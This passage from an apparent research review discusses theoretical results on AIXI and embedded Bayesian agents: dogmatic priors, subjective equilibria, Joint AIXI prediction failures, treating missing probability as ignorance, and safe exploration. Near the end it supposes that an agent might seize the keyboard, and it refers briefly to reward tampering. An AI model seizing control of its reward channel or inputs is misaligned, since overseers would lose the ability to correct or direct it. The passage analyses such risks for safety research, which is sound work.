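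This does not solve the problem of bad priors. The paper proves that in any environment with several agents, any deterministic policies form a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. This means each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing the agent sees contradicts those beliefs. For example, two agents might press A forever for a reward of 0.5 because each is convinced that pressing B leads to hell, although both would get 1 by pressing B. Subjective equilibrium therefore excludes no deterministic policies, much as Pareto optimality excludes no policy at all.

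Embeddedness can even make dogmatic beliefs worse. AIXI avoids B because of what it expects B to cause. An embedded agent may also take its own decision to press B as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, which gives it another reason never to press B and test its beliefs.

An example from the paper shows how a small difference between priors can change behaviour permanently. Two ordinary Bayesian agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Each agent cares only about its next reward and gives a probability α to an environment that copies its own action. The rest of its prior covers ordinary opponents. The agents end up cooperating if

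α > m/(1 + m)

where m is the probability that an ordinary opponent would keep defecting forever if both players defected. If m is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. Agents with α = 0.21 learn to cooperate, and agents with α = 0.19 learn to defect, although the game is the same.

The paper suggests a possible remedy: adapting Thompson sampling and similar exploration strategies to embedded agents. It acknowledges that these strategies often lead to unsafe behaviour, and calls safe exploration that still overcomes dogmatic beliefs a critical open challenge.

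#### Predicting actions and observations together

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, including the agent's actions, so it also shifts weight towards programs that predicted those actions well.

They prove that this predictor can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequence of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the action, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards so far falls to zero. AIXI's own mixture can't fail like this, because the probability it gives to that sequence never falls below the environment's prior weight.

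The failure disappears for deterministic environments if the predictor rescales its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. It then learns to predict any such environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the problem is still open.

#### Other goals and missing probability

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalizes AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history. Wyeth and Hutter argue that letting users specify the agent's goal directly may be desirable for AI alignment. This addresses the arguments about reward buttons, since the agent no longer has to maximize an external signal. It does not settle which prior the agent should have, so an agent with any goal can still give too much weight to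 a world in which one untried action ruins everything it cares about.

The generalization also raises the question of how to interpret programs that stop producing output, which make the probabilities of what comes next sum to less than one. Researchers usually treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and judging a policy by the worst possible continuation.

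The choice can reverse the agent's preferences. In an example from the paper, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If ending the interaction means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, because the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. No lower reward is possible in this example.

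The two interpretations agree if rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, as in the standard theory. Wyeth and Hutter note that viewing the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism about it. Their generalized agent therefore needs a further assumption, which a safety argument would have to state.

### Do worst cases matter?

The natural objection is that all these theorems rely on adversarial constructions. Nobody would deliberately choose a dogmatic reference machine, and no real system has to succeed in every computable environment.

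The objection is strongest when an adversary controls something that the agent would normally control itself. In Wyeth and Hutter's result, an adversary chooses the actions that defeat Joint AIXI's predictor. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the agent's real policy might never produce those actions, so they do not know whether Joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. In Orseau's theorem, by contrast, AIXI's own decisions lead to the failure.

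The objection is partly right about dogmatic priors, but the tampering example needs only two plausible models whose programs differ in length by a few bits. A safety argument whose conclusion reverses after such a small change is fragile, whether or not anyone would build a dogmatic machine.

Because of how it generalizes, a trained system may in effect rule out many computable environments, in which case Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. Its safety then depends on whether it has ruled out the right ones. If it has learned to rule out Pit, it will confidently press B when it is in Pit.

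The theorems are therefore most useful for identifying the assumptions that a guarantee has to state. Cohen and colleagues use their result in this way. They argue that researchers need to decide what exactly they want from safe exploration, since familiar goals such as asymptotic optimality are unsuitable. Without knowing which formal results are possible, they add, even experimental work is in a sense aimless. They also review existing approaches, and each one needs an assumption of its own:

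| Approach | What has to be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Explore in a simulation | The simulation contains the dangers of the real environment |
| Copy an expert | The expert is safe, and the agent copies accurately |
| Take only actions that can probably be undone | The agent can tell in advance which actions those are |
| Penalize risk | The agent's estimates of risk are good enough for actions it has not tried |

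Arguments that an agent is safe have to meet the same standard. In the keyboard example, a Bayes-optimal agent may leave the keyboard alone or try to seize it at the first opportunity, depending on its prior. A Bayesian agent therefore can't be assumed safe on the grounds that it stops exploring when exploration looks too risky.
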